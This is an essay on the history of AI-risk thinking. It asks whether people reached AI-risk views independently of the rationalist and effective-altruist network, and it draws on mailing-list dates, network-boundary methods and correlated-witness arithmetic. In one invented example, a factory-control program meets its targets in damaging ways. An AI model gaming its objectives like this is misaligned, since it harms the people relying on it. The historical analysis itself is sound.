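# Where the rationalist and effective-altruist network begins in the history of AI risk

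## Which groups and dates are in dispute?

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden and colleagues, 2023) sets a similar threshold, counting harms at least as morally significant as human extinction. Much of the early organised work on the subject came from people and organisations now called rationalist or effective-altruist. Writers on the history of the idea often ask whether anyone came to worry about AI risk independently of that network. The answer depends on when the network began and whom it included.

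The philosopher Nick Bostrom is the hardest person to place, because the facts support describing him as either an outsider or an early insider. In the late 1990s he published on superintelligence, his word for an intellect far beyond the best human minds in practically every field, and in 2005 he opened the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Effective altruism had no name until December 2011, when seventeen people chose one by vote, as MacAskill (2019) recounts in *The Definition of Effective Altruism*. Going by that date, Bostrom was an outsider who reached AI risk separately, years before the movement existed. But he also looks like an early insider, because he co-founded a transhumanist association in 1998 and by late 2006 was contributing to the blog where the rationalist community started to gather.

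Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond human biological limits, for example by living much longer or enhancing their minds. The rationalist community gathered around two blogs, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, to study how human reasoning goes wrong and how to improve it. LessWrong opened in 2009, though the encyclopedia article *Rationalist community* traces the community to earlier blogs, including Overcoming Bias. Effective altruism is the movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. Its Oxford founders worked first on charitable giving and then on career choice.

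A person can belong to one of these circles and have no interest in the others. Many effective altruists work on malaria or factory farming and give little thought to superintelligence, and many transhumanists have never pledged money to charity. The circles also took up AI risk at different times. *Timeline of AI safety*, on the Timelines wiki, describes AI safety work between 2000 and 2012 as closely tied to transhumanism and says its links with effective altruism strengthened in 2013. The transhumanist connection is therefore older by more than a decade, and most of the disagreement about where the network's boundary lies concerns how to interpret that connection.

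The idea that thinking machines might endanger humanity is older than all of these circles. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task could design still better machines, which would set off an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind. Good called such a machine the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge drew on Good's argument in a 1993 essay that popularised the word "singularity" for the upheaval that would follow. Vinge listed "physical extinction of the human race" among the possible results. Burden and colleagues regard most of this twentieth-century writing as extremely speculative. They date a more rigorous treatment, using decision theory and probability, to the 2000s,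 and tell that part of the history mainly through Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky.

### The people and the groups

According to Timelines' *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, Bostrom studied for a doctorate in philosophy at the London School of Economics from 1996 to 2000, lectured at Yale, and came to Oxford as a postdoctoral fellow in 2003. He directed the Future of Humanity Institute from its opening until it closed in April 2024. Yudkowsky, a writer and AI researcher, co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 and later started LessWrong.

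Robin Hanson is the American economist who started Overcoming Bias. In late 2008 he and Yudkowsky argued there in a long series of posts about whether AI would overtake humanity very quickly, a prospect they nicknamed "foom".

Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher trained in computational neuroscience, joined Bostrom's institute in January 2006, and the two wrote a technical roadmap for copying a human brain into a computer. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, published with Bostrom in 2006 on bias in the debate over human enhancement. He later founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to effective charities. William MacAskill, a Scottish philosopher, built up Giving What We Can with Ord, co-founded the careers project 80,000 Hours, and argued for the name "effective altruism" before the vote.

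These six people founded, ran or wrote for most of the groups below.

| Began | Group | What it was | Founders and early figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Extropians mailing list | Email discussion among the transhumanists around the Extropy Institute | Max More, Tom Morrow |
| 1998 | World Transhumanist Association | International association of transhumanists, now Humanity+ | Nick Bostrom, David Pearce |
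| February 2000 | SL4 mailing list | Email discussion of superintelligent AI, transhumanism and threats to human survival | Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| July 2000 | Singularity Institute | Nonprofit for building superintelligent AI, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins, Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| June 2005 | Future of Humanity Institute | Research institute at Oxford on humanity's long-term prospects | Nick Bostrom |
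| November 2006 | Overcoming Bias | Blog on errors in human reasoning | Robin Hanson, with Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Sandberg among the contributors |
| February 2009 | LessWrong | Community blog on rationality, which grew from Yudkowsky's posts on Overcoming Bias | Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| December 2011 | Centre for Effective Altruism | Umbrella charity for Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours | William MacAskill, Toby Ord and others |

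Sources disagree about when the SL4 mailing list began. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of Yudkowsky's scale of how startling people find ideas about future technology, and he meant the list for people whom nothing on the scale would startle. A history page on LessWrong dates its creation to "around 2001". Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the first email to 6 February 2000. The earlier date is right, because messages from that spring survive. In one of them, Greg A (2000) replied on 2 April to a post sent to the list on 12 March. SL4 was therefore running some months before the Singularity Institute existed.

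The March post also reproduced a *Washington Post* report on Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, who had just warned that new technologies could bring about "something like extinction" within two generations. Joy was worried about robots more intelligent than people, engineered organisms and self-replicating machines. Greg A answered with a plan to extend human control of the universe through successive waves of automation, while limiting the growth enough to preserve "our essential humanity".

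### The founding of the Singularity Institute

The Singularity Institute is more closely associated with AI risk than any of the other groups, but it began with a different purpose. Yudkowsky wrote the first version of the essay "Staring into the Singularity" in November 1996, when he was seventeen, and published an outline for a superhuman AI in 1998. In March 1999 he launched a mailing list for "Singularitarians", people who wanted to bring the singularity about. Yudkowsky (1999) introduced the list in *Singularitarians*. He called the Extropians list its original parent and admired the talk there, but recorded a repeated complaint that the Extropians gave too little attention to practical matters and what to do now.

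Yudkowsky (2000) answered that complaint himself on 1 January 2000, when he announced *The Plan to Singularity*. He proposed using open-source software to start an AI industry and reach the singularity that way, with a target date of 2010. He sent the plan to the Extropians and to his own list, and on 27 July he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins (then Sabine Stoeckel). By September he had marked large parts of the plan obsolete, partly because the institute now existed and partly because his ideas about AI design had changed.

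The institute's tax filings stated its mission as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, a notice from Yudkowsky from about April 2001, said more explicitly that the long-term purpose was to "directly implement the Singularity". The institute planned to do this by building a seed AI, a program that can understand and rewrite itself, and teaching it until it became the first AI to surpass human beings. That summer the institute began work on Flare, a programming language for this purpose, and cancelled it in 2003.

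In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, Yudkowsky (2008) criticized his own strategies from 1996 to 2000, which aimed for "a superintelligence, any superintelligence, as fast as possible". He had assumed that any progress toward one was purely good, and only later accepted that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. Around 2000 he started to work on how to give an AI a morality, under the name "Friendly AI", but at first only as a contingency plan in case his earlier views on ethics were mistaken. He still planned to build a superintelligence as soon as money allowed.

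Yudkowsky already wrote a good deal about danger in his work for the institute. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), he asked whether an AI beyond human level would act in ways "benevolent or malevolent, safe or uncaring", and set out design features meant to make it benevolent. Burden and colleagues quote his default scenario from this period, in which the first self-modifying AI to pass human level acquires the potential for nearly absolute physical power over the world. They add that he seems to have thought such a system controllable if its makers could make it Friendly.

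Yudkowsky writes in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) that he saw the full danger in late 2002. A companion essay, *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), explains what changed. While trying to write a science-fiction story, he had invented a physical effect that forced a particular outcome to occur, with no mind behind it. He already had two other examples of things that produce unlikely results, human intelligence and natural selection, and after adding the third, he asked what they had in common. His answer was the "optimization process", anything that squeezes the future into a narrow region of what is possible.

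On this view, an AI has a model that links actions to outcomes and a function that ranks the outcomes. If the ranking changes, the same machinery will steer the world toward different outcomes with equal skill, so intelligence alone does not guarantee good goals. Yudkowsky later concluded that the goal system he had designed in 1997 would have wiped out the human species and turned everything within its reach into general-purpose tools, including "computers without programs to run". He decided to stop and to admit that he did not yet know how to build such a machine safely.

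The date of Yudkowsky's change of mind, about 2002, is uncertain. He wrote these essays six years after the events, and he concedes in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that he is unsure of their order, "let alone what year". A commenter under the essay remembered most of the change happening about a year earlier. According to Timelines, the mission in the institute's tax filings changed only in 2007, to developing "safe, stable and self-modifying" AI and fostering a research community around it. In 2010 the filings first mentioned improving humanity's chance of surviving future technology. Burden and colleagues think it unclear exactly when the institute turned from creating advanced AI to addressing its dangers. The documents fit a slow turn better than a sudden one, since Yudkowsky added a safeguard in 2000 and 2001 and changed his mind in about 2002, and the institute changed its official purpose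 several years after that.

The founding dates in the table therefore do not show when members came to believe in AI risk. Someone who joined SL4 in 2000, or donated to the Singularity Institute when it began accepting donations in April 2001, was joining people who talked constantly about superintelligence, but many of them wanted it to arrive soon. Showing that a member worried about AI risk requires evidence beyond their membership.

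### The four cases

Whether Bostrom was an outsider or an insider comes down to how one decides the following cases.

1. The Extropians talked about superintelligence by email from 1991. They were either the network's first members or a separate movement from which it later drew people and ideas.
2. Bostrom and Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, before any rationalist blog or effective-altruist charity existed. It may belong to the network or only to the history of transhumanism.
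3. Bostrom wrote his first papers on superintelligence in the late 1990s, either as a participant in a shared conversation or as a philosopher working on his own.
4. The Future of Humanity Institute opened in 2005, more than six years before the vote on the name "effective altruism". It was either part of the network from the start or an Oxford research institute that joined it later.

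## Why does the edge of the network decide who counts as independent?

A person arrived independently if they came to believe in AI risk without the network's influence. A historian can ask whether the person had any contact with the network before forming the view, whether the person and the network took the idea from the same earlier text or thinker, and whether the person would have reached the view if the network had never existed. These tests can give different results for the same person.

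### An invented example

Suppose that in 2001 a few dozen people on a mailing list believe that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, and that three other people come to believe it that year.

Marta is a librarian who has never heard of the list and has had no contact with its founders. While cataloguing old books, she finds I. J. Good's 1965 paper on the intelligence explosion, and it convinces her. She would have believed the idea without the founders, but they got it from the same paper.

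Tomas, an engineer, joined the list two years earlier to read about life extension. He has seen a few posts on AI but mostly ignored them. At work, a program he wrote to run a factory keeps meeting its targets in damaging ways, and he concludes that a far more capable program could be lethal. Tomas had contact with the group, but his evidence came from the factory, and he would have drawn the same conclusion if the list had not existed.

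Ines is a student who knows nobody on the list and has read nothing on the subject. She enters an essay competition on what could go wrong with thinking machines and works out the danger for herself. A member of the list had anonymously chosen the question and paid for the prize. Without the list, there would have been no competition, and Ines would have spent the summer studying medieval trade. She therefore counts as independent under the tests for contact and common source, but not under the counterfactual test.

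The three kinds of dependence also differ in how easy they are to detect. A researcher could find Tomas's subscription in the list's archive in a few minutes. Marta's source is harder to find if she never cites it, and Ines's essay wouldn't show who paid for the prize. Contact is therefore the easiest test to apply, but it is misleading in Tomas's case.

### Credit and multiple discovery

Historians care about independence partly because they want to give credit correctly. Marta deserves some credit for spreading Good's argument, while Tomas deserves credit for coming up with a new one. Historians also want to know whether the idea was bound to appear. If several unconnected people reached it, it would probably have appeared without any one of them, perhaps a few years later.

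Sociologists have asked the same question about science. Robert Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, used "multiples" to mean discoveries that scientists make independently, at about the same time or years apart. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had listed about 150 in 1922. The usual explanation is that a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough researchers are working on the problem. Merton pointed out that this explanation was itself a multiple, since historians, inventors, lawyers, Marxists and anti-Marxists had all put it forward over the previous century and a half.

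In an earlier paper, from 1961, Merton proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", including those that only one person seems to have made. The blog post *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts his example of Henry Cavendish. Many of Cavendish's discoveries remained unknown after his death, and other scientists made them again. Because they had no access to his work, this is about as close as history comes to testing whether others would have made a discovery if the first person hadn't.

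Merton did not think that this made every discovery inevitable. The record usually shows who solved a problem and omits those who tried and failed, so nobody knows how many people it takes to make a solution likely. A history of AI risk can easily have the same gap, because it will name the people who came to worry and probably miss any computer scientist who briefly considered the risk in 1985 and dismissed it.

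He also didn't believe that any scientist thinks in isolation. Scientists who live far apart, he wrote, respond to "much the same social and intellectual forces". Two programmers who had never met or read the same books might both have started to worry about AI in 1997, when IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion. They would count as independent under a test based on contact, even though the same event would explain both beliefs.

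People's own accounts of their originality also need some care. Merton's rule of thumb was that when a biographer says a scientist cared little about priority, a priority dispute is likely to turn up a few pages later. The surgeon Harvey Cushing described his colleague William Halsted as indifferent to priority, but Halsted had written in a letter that he anticipated all of a rival's work on cocaine as an anaesthetic "by about six years". Science rewards originality, which gives people a motive to remember an idea as their own, so a dated document is better evidence than a memoir.

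Merton also thought that multiples help to confirm a discovery, though he added that scientists have sometimes reached the same error independently. Independence therefore matters even to people who care little about history. If many capable thinkers believe in AI risk, their agreement may be a reason to believe in it, and a stronger one the more independently they reached it.

### Galton's problem

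Anthropologists met this difficulty in the 1880s. In 1888 Edward Tylor presented a survey of marriage customs among about 350 peoples to the Anthropological Institute in London. In *On a Method of Investigating the Development of Institutions* (1889), he looked for customs that occurred together more often than chance would predict. More than thirty peoples named a father after his child, as when a missionary with a daughter called Mary became "father of Mary". In twenty-two of these peoples, husbands also lived with the wife's family. Tylor calculated that chance might have produced eleven. He hoped to use such patterns to infer the "causes acting over the whole range of mankind".

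The statistician Francis Galton was in the audience. His objection, published in *Discussion on 'On a method of investigating the development of institutions'* (1889), was that similar customs might be due to borrowing or common descent. *Parasites and politics* (Bromham, Hua and colleagues, 2018) summarises his point by describing customs from a common source as duplicate copies of one original. They are therefore not separate results of a general cause. Suppose that twelve of Tylor's twenty-two peoples had inherited both customs from a single ancestral people. Those twelve would count as one, reducing the tally from twenty-two to eleven. The number expected by chance would also drop, but much of the surplus that had surprised Tylor would be gone.

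Researchers still make this mistake with nations. In *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023) reviewed 100 highly cited studies and found that few allowed for the ties between countries. When they reanalysed twelve published correlations with suitable controls, half of the estimates became compatible with no association. They also simulated data in which nearby countries closely resembled one another but the two variables had no causal connection. Ordinary regression on these data produced a false positive up to 77% of the time, compared with the 5% expected by chance.

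### How much a repeated source is worth

Simple arithmetic shows how much less evidence witnesses provide when they copy one another. The numbers here are illustrative, not estimates of how strong the case for AI risk is.

A claim with 1 to 10 odds of being true has a probability of about 9%. If five witnesses support it after investigating separately, and each one's word doubles the odds, the five doublings multiply the odds by 32 and raise the probability to about 76%. If all five are instead repeating one source, which is as reliable as a single witness, the odds double only once and the probability rises to about 17%.

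Most real groups fall between these extremes. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (2021) gives the example of financial consultants who base their recommendations on the same dataset. Each consultant may do some original analysis, but an error in the data will affect them all. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources provides as much information as some smaller number of independent ones. For n equally good witnesses, that effective number is

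n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ, the Greek letter rho, is the correlation between any two of them once the truth is fixed. The qualification is important. Two good witnesses will often agree simply because both are observing the same facts, and ρ leaves that agreement out. It measures how far they tend to go wrong together. At ρ = 0 their errors have nothing to do with one another, and at ρ = 1 each witness duplicates the other.

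The formula comes from the variance of an average, the usual measure of its spread. If n measurements have unrelated errors, the variance of their average is 1/n of the variance of a single measurement. If the errors are correlated, the shared part does not cancel out, and the fraction is (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. Setting this equal to 1/m and solving for m gives the number of independent measurements whose average would have the same variance. Kahn's *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) derives the same expression for equally accurate experts who state probabilities. In that model, the expression is the ratio of the group's evidence to one expert's, measured on a logarithmic scale where each doubling of the odds adds the same amount.

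For ten witnesses, each of whom would double the odds alone, the results are as follows.

| Correlation ρ | Effective number of witnesses | Ten witnesses multiply the odds by | Upper limit on the effective number, however many witnesses there are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,024 | None |
| 0.2 | About 3.6 | About 12 | 5 |
| 0.5 | About 1.8 | About 3.5 | 2 |

The upper limit is 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.5 a thousand witnesses count as slightly fewer than two independent ones. Kahn also simulated groups of ten experts at these three correlations. A method that treated the experts as independent did as well as any other when they were, but its accuracy fell steeply as the correlation and the number of experts rose.

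A historian cannot calculate ρ from old letters and mailing lists, but can look at the reasons people gave. *Tell Me Why* (Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues, 2025) models each person's belief as a sum of pieces of information, some of them shared with other people. If people report only how confident they are, a listener cannot tell which pieces overlap and may count them twice. If they explain their reasons, the listener can ignore what earlier speakers contributed and count only what is new. For example, someone who had read Good would learn little from Marta but something new from Tomas's factory.

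### What happens when the edge moves

Examining reasons one by one is slow, so it is tempting to use membership of the network as a shortcut. People inside it are then treated as repeating one another, while people outside it are treated as independent.

Suppose ten people believe in AI risk and, on a narrow definition, three of them belong to the network. If we count those three as one witness and the other seven separately, we have eight witnesses. A broader definition that includes some older mailing lists puts eight of the ten in the network, which leaves only three witnesses, the network and two outsiders. If each witness doubles the odds, the odds are multiplied by 256 on the narrow definition and by 8 on the broad one, even though what the ten people read, whom they wrote to and when they changed their minds are the same in both cases.

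Either count could be badly wrong, because the correct discount depends on what the ten people learned from one another. The narrow definition misses ties that are older than the label, so it can count two people as independent even if they argued about superintelligence by email in 1997, before either had heard of effective altruism. The broad definition can treat two people as copies because they subscribed to the same mailing list, even if neither read the other's messages.

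Moving the edge also changes what the tests for independence mean. The result of the test for contact depends on which starting date is chosen for the network, so Bostrom can look like either an outsider or an early insider.

The result of the counterfactual test also depends on how the network is defined. Without the effective altruists of 2011, there would still have been Good's paper, Vinge's essay and twenty years of discussion, so most early believers would probably have reached their view anyway. Removing everyone who had discussed superintelligence on the mailing lists since 1991 would take away much more, and it is harder to say who would still have reached that view. The test for a common source is less sensitive to the definition, because whether two people both read Good is the same under any of them. But a definition based on shared ideas could place Good himself inside the network.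 A writer who defines the network by label, formal ties, conversation or ideas therefore decides part of the answer in advance.

### Shared origins, truth and influence

The origin of a belief has no bearing on whether it is true, and philosophers call the mistake of rejecting a belief because of where it came from the genetic fallacy. A critic who dismissed AI risk because its early believers all knew one another would be committing it. Good's argument is equally strong or weak whoever passes it on. A witness who only repeats another multiplies the odds by one, which leaves them unchanged. The shared origin therefore removes only the extra support that the repetition appeared to give.

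A person who hears an argument from a friend can also contribute by checking it. If Tomas had spent a month looking for a mistake in the posts on AI and found none, his agreement would be worth more than repetition, provided he would have spoken up if he had found one. It is hard to judge how much more, because of the gap Merton noticed in the history of science. People who found a mistake may have lost interest and left the list, and later historians would hear mostly from those who stayed.

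Contact also does not prove influence. Tomas was a subscriber for two years and took his view from somewhere else. To show this, a historian would want a dated statement of his argument and a record of the events at the factory that led to it. Borrowed phrases or an acknowledgement would suggest that the list did influence him. Where no such evidence survives, assuming independence is not the cautious choice. Bromham and colleagues make this argument about cultures. A researcher who declines to estimate how societies are related in effect assumes that the Netherlands is no more likely to resemble Belgium than to resemble Zimbabwe. Two people who spent five years on one mailing list are more likely to share sources than two strangers, so a reasonable guess at ρ for them would be above zero and below one.

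The direction of influence matters for credit but doesn't change the count of witnesses. Suppose the founders of the list had taken the idea from a retired engineer's pamphlet and never thought about it further. The engineer would deserve credit for reaching the view independently, but the engineer and the founders together would still count as one witness.

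## By what rules can the edge of a network be drawn?

Before sociologists can measure a network, they have to decide which people and relationships to include, which is known as the boundary specification problem. *The Boundary Specification Problem in Network Analysis* (Laumann, Marsden and colleagues, 1983) describes two general approaches. A realist boundary follows what the members themselves recognise. Kossinets (2008), in *Effects of missing data in social networks*, quotes the chapter's condition that the network be "consciously experienced as such by the actors composing it". A nominalist boundary is imposed by the researcher for a purpose. For example, the 500 top companies in a country make a convenient set to study, whether or not their directors feel they belong together.

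Borgatti and Halgin argue in *On Network Theory* (2011) that much of the worry about boundaries comes from confusing networks with groups. A group has insiders and outsiders, even if some people are hard to place. A network is a set of people and a type of tie, both of which the researcher chooses, and it has no natural edge. Rationalists and effective altruists form both a group and a network. Who belonged to the community in 2013 is a question about the group, and what its members said about themselves is good evidence. Whether a philosopher could have picked up an idea from someone else in 1998 is a question about ties, which may extend far beyond any boundary the members would have recognised.

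The same group of people can therefore have more than one defensible boundary, but not every boundary suits every question. Small, Perry and colleagues (2021), who updated the chapter, stress that the boundary has to fit the process under study. Here the process is the spread of a belief, so a good boundary should include the routes the belief could have travelled.

### Four rules

The name boundary counts only people and organisations that used the rationalist or effective-altruist label, so the network can't begin before the label existed. The evidence is a dated text in which people apply the label to themselves or their organisation. This rule comes closest to the realist approach because it follows what people called themselves, and two historians who apply it will usually get the same answer. However, it can leave out people who did the same things before the label existed, and people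 who did them later but refused the label.

*Scale-free identity* (2024), a study of how social network science emerged, gives an idea of how much a name can miss. It found the phrase "social network" in the records of 23,568 publications. A looser search, for records with both words but not necessarily together, found 44,307, so almost half of those records did not contain the phrase. Some of the extra publications were only remotely relevant, and the true size of the field presumably lies between the two counts.

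The institutional boundary counts people who had a formal tie to the network's organisations at the time, such as a post, an advisory role, funding or a joint project. Staff lists, grant records and annual reports can show such a tie and often date it to the month. Marin and Wellman (2011), in *Social Network Analysis*, illustrate this kind of rule with heart research, where a sociologist might include everyone employed in a hospital cardiology department. The rule identifies the people whom an organisation could pay or direct, but it misses friendships and private letters. Kossinets recounts a study of romantic relationships at a large American high school, where counting only couples within the school would have missed more than half of the relationships that pupils reported over 18 months.

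Formal ties also differ in strength. Marin and Wellman point out that a university department has full-time, visiting and retired professors, and that treating them all as members hides these differences. In the same way, an adviser who let a charity list them on its website but never attended a meeting would count as much as its director.

The conversation boundary includes everyone who took part in the shared mailing lists and meetings from 1991 on. To apply it, the historian needs message archives and attendance lists. This rule includes people who argued about superintelligence for years without holding any formal position, which matters because ideas spread through talk at least as easily as through employment. But the historian can easily mistake presence for contact. A list with 300 subscribers contains 44,850 possible pairs, many of whom may never have exchanged a word. Cui (2026),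 in *Network Analysis in Communication Research*, warns that a link based on shared affiliation "does not record contact". Replies are better evidence than subscriptions, and Kossinets describes an approach that relies on them to record who interacts with whom in a given setting.

The idea boundary is meant to be the widest. It counts everyone who held or drew on the transhumanist and singularity ideas, whether or not they had met the others. The evidence is a text in which the person states the idea, preferably acknowledging its source. This rule can detect influence through reading, which an email archive would not record. It would include Marta the librarian, who read Good's paper.

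A rule based on shared beliefs may lead a historian to treat a resemblance as a connection. Borgatti and Halgin note that shared beliefs are not, strictly speaking, social ties. People who already agree may seek each other out, or friends may come to agree, and the historian cannot tell which happened from the resemblance alone. The rule can also include nearly everyone who believes in AI risk, because most arguments for the risk involve a machine far more intelligent than people.

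The four rules do not produce neatly nested boundaries, with the name boundary in the middle and the idea boundary on the outside. An accountant at the Singularity Institute who found the subject silly would be inside the institutional boundary but outside the idea boundary. A hostile critic who posted to the Extropians list every week would be inside the conversation but might have rejected everything the others believed.

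### A network of six people

The conversation boundary also makes it hard to know where to stop. Marin and Wellman describe a method that starts from a few people who clearly belong, adds everyone with a certain kind of tie to them, then adds those people's contacts, and so on. An invented network of six people and five ties shows what can happen.

| Since | Tie | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Chen and Emil write papers together | Strong |
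| 1997 | Anna and Boris run a small charity | Strong |
| 1998 | Anna and Chen sometimes answer each other's posts on a mailing list | Weak |
| 2005 | Boris and Dalia share an office | Strong |
| 2012 | Chen and Fatima meet at a conference and keep in touch | Weak |

Anna is the starting point. She has ties to Boris and Chen, so the first step brings the total to three. Boris has a tie to Dalia, and Chen has ties to Emil and Fatima, so the second step brings in everyone. Emil may never have heard of Anna, but he is now in her network because his co-author Chen has exchanged a few messages with her.

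If everyone had 20 contacts and no two people shared any except the person who linked them, a network traced from one person would include 21 people after one step, 401 after two and 7,621 after three. Real people's contacts overlap, which slows the growth, but a rule that allows any kind of tie and any number of steps will still soon take in people whom nobody would call members.

A historian can restrict the ties in two ways, by strength and by date. Both restrictions shrink Anna's network, but they keep different people.

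| Ties that count | One step from Anna | Two steps from Anna | Total, with Anna |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Boris, Chen | Dalia, Emil, Fatima | 6 |
| Strong ties only | Boris | Dalia | 3 |
| Ties that existed by 2002 | Boris, Chen | Emil | 4 |
| Strong ties that existed by 2002 | Boris | Nobody | 2 |

Counting only strong ties can remove the ties that matter most, even though it seems the more careful choice. Borgatti and Halgin explain why with a theory that the sociologist Mark Granovetter published in 1973. Close friends tend to know the same people and hear the same news. A tie that connects two otherwise separate circles is usually weak, so acquaintances are a better source of new ideas than close friends. Anna's tie to Chen is of this kind. If she first read about superintelligence in one of Chen's posts, a strong-tie rule would exclude the tie through which the idea reached her.

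A narrow boundary that leaves out a single person can also hide a common source. Suppose the historian excludes Chen, who never held a post at any of the organisations. Three of the five ties disappear, and Emil and Fatima have no ties left. If both believe in AI risk, they look like two independent witnesses, although both may have heard the argument from Chen. *Missing data in multiplex networks* (2014) gives a similar example from a university, where two employees have no connection inside their department but both work with the same person in another.

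### The date of a tie

The choice of year is separate from the choice of rule, because any of the four rules can be applied to any year. Fatima's meeting with Chen in 2012 is not evidence that she was inside the network in 2002, however close the two later became. A historian who works backwards from a recent list of members can easily mistake later ties for earlier ones, because the list doesn't include the dates when people met.

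Even a cut-off year is only an approximation. Suppose that Emil wrote in 1997 that AI might wipe out humanity. He is inside Anna's network as it stood in 2002, but he cannot have got the idea from her through Chen, because she and Chen were not in touch by 1997. Anna could have got it from Emil. Independence depends on whether a tie is older than the belief, and people came to the belief at different times.

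Ties also end. If Anna and Chen had stopped writing in 2000, Chen would no longer have been part of her circle in 2002, but he would still have remembered what she had taught him. A study of membership should count only the ties that were active at the time, while a study of influence should also count those that had ended.

Some network researchers take this precaution. *Attention shapes collective decisions for the Antarctic global commons* (2026) maps how policy concerns are linked, in order to explain which new ones participants took up. Its main map uses only records from before each change to be explained. A second map, based on the full record, showed the same general pattern, so hindsight did little harm in that case. But in Anna's network, using the full record would add Dalia and Fatima to the people of 2002.

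In *Meaning and understanding in the history of ideas* (1969), the historian Quentin Skinner made a related complaint, that scholars read later doctrines into earlier texts. One of his examples is Marsilius of Padua, a medieval writer who distinguished a ruler's executive role from the people's legislative role. Scholars had debated whether Marsilius founded the doctrine of the separation of powers, which holds that political freedom depends on keeping the two roles apart. Skinner traced that doctrine to an argument about the fall of the Roman Republic, first made some two centuries after Marsilius died. Marsilius had taken his remarks from Aristotle, and they were not about political freedom. Skinner made a similar point about John Locke, writing that "Locke at thirty is evidently not yet 'Locke'", since Locke in his thirties would have rejected the liberal politics of his fifties.

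The warning applies to groups as well. A transhumanist in 1998 could not have intended to join effective altruism or to stay out of it, because the movement did not yet exist. Similarly, Yudkowsky was not yet warning against superintelligence in 1996.

Skinner's rule covers only what people could have meant, so a historian can still report what their actions led to. A historian can accurately write that some people on a mailing list in 1998 later founded a movement, but not that they were already members of it. Alexander, in *The Triumvirate of the Cambridge School*, thinks that Skinner pushed his method too far, and recalls a critic's finding that Skinner's own later book broke many of its precepts. Alexander prefers the more tolerant standard of J. G. A. Pocock, another historian of political thought, who allowed historians to use general categories if they could verify separately that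 the people in the story used those categories at the time. By that standard, "transhumanist" is a fair description of someone in 1998, when Bostrom and Pearce put the word in the name of their association, but "effective altruist" is not.

A person, an organisation and a text can also fall on different sides of the network's edge. Boris joined Anna's circle in 1997, but the circle had no influence on the paper he published in 1994. If he works at a university and starts a charity with Anna, the university does not become part of the network. The newspaper report on Bill Joy's warning reached the SL4 list in March 2000, which made the report part of the conversation without making Joy a participant. Dating and placing each paper separately is therefore safer than relying on its author's later reputation.

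### A measured boundary

Researchers have measured one boundary in the study of AI's dangers, between work on AI safety and work on AI ethics. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, a 2026 conference paper, Roytburg and Miller associate safety with very capable systems, deceptive behaviour and existential risk, and ethics with present harms, social bias and flaws in how companies build their systems.

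Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched these for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard irrelevant papers, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. A paper counted as pure safety if all its matching keywords came from the safety list, as pure ethics if they all came from the ethics list, and otherwise as mixed. They classified authors by combining the scores of their papers, and linked any two people who had written a paper together. They excluded authors with only one paper because the network would otherwise have been too sparse to analyse. This reduced it to 4,564 people.

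In this network, 83.1% of ties joined two authors from the same side. The share was lower for each side alone, at 73.5% of ties involving safety authors and 68.2% of ties involving ethics authors, because a tie across the divide lowers both sides' percentages but counts only once in the total. For every tie across the divide, there were about 2.8 ties within safety and 2.1 within ethics, so about 4.9 of every 5.9 ties, or 83%, joined authors from the same side.

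The arithmetic works only if the count excludes every tie to a mixed author. Mixed authors made up 51% of the network, so the main result covers only the specialists and omits the people most likely to connect the two sides. The specialists do have more ties within their own side than chance would predict, since random pairing would put only about half of their ties there. But a different rule for mixed authors would have produced a different figure.

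The gap is smaller on the study's other measures. Chains of up to five co-authorships connected 16.9% of the pairs with one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller assigned the labels at random. Anna's network took in everyone within two steps, but most pairs here remained unconnected after five, partly because writing a paper together takes much more effort than answering a post. Roytburg and Miller also found that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two sides, which they take as a sign that the links are fragile. With random labels the figure was 52.9%, so most of this concentration is due to the central position of a few prolific authors and has little to do with the divide between safety and ethics.

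A historian cannot project these results back to the 1990s. The data start in 2020 and, as Roytburg and Miller acknowledge, exclude earlier foundational work, journals and preprints. Much of the early discussion took place in emails and in essays by single authors, so a co-authorship network would show few ties among people who had argued with one another for years. The keywords come from surveys of the two modern fields, and using them to sort the writers of 1998 would repeat the mistake scholars made about Marsilius.

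The study also draws a different line from the one in dispute here, since a safety researcher may have no connection with effective altruism and an effective altruist may never publish at a conference. Roytburg and Miller write that effective altruism has heavily influenced AI safety, but they say this as background and did not measure it. A comparable study of the 1990s would need dated replies from the mailing-list archives, and it would still miss what people said in private.

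## Did effective altruism and the rationalist community exist before their names?

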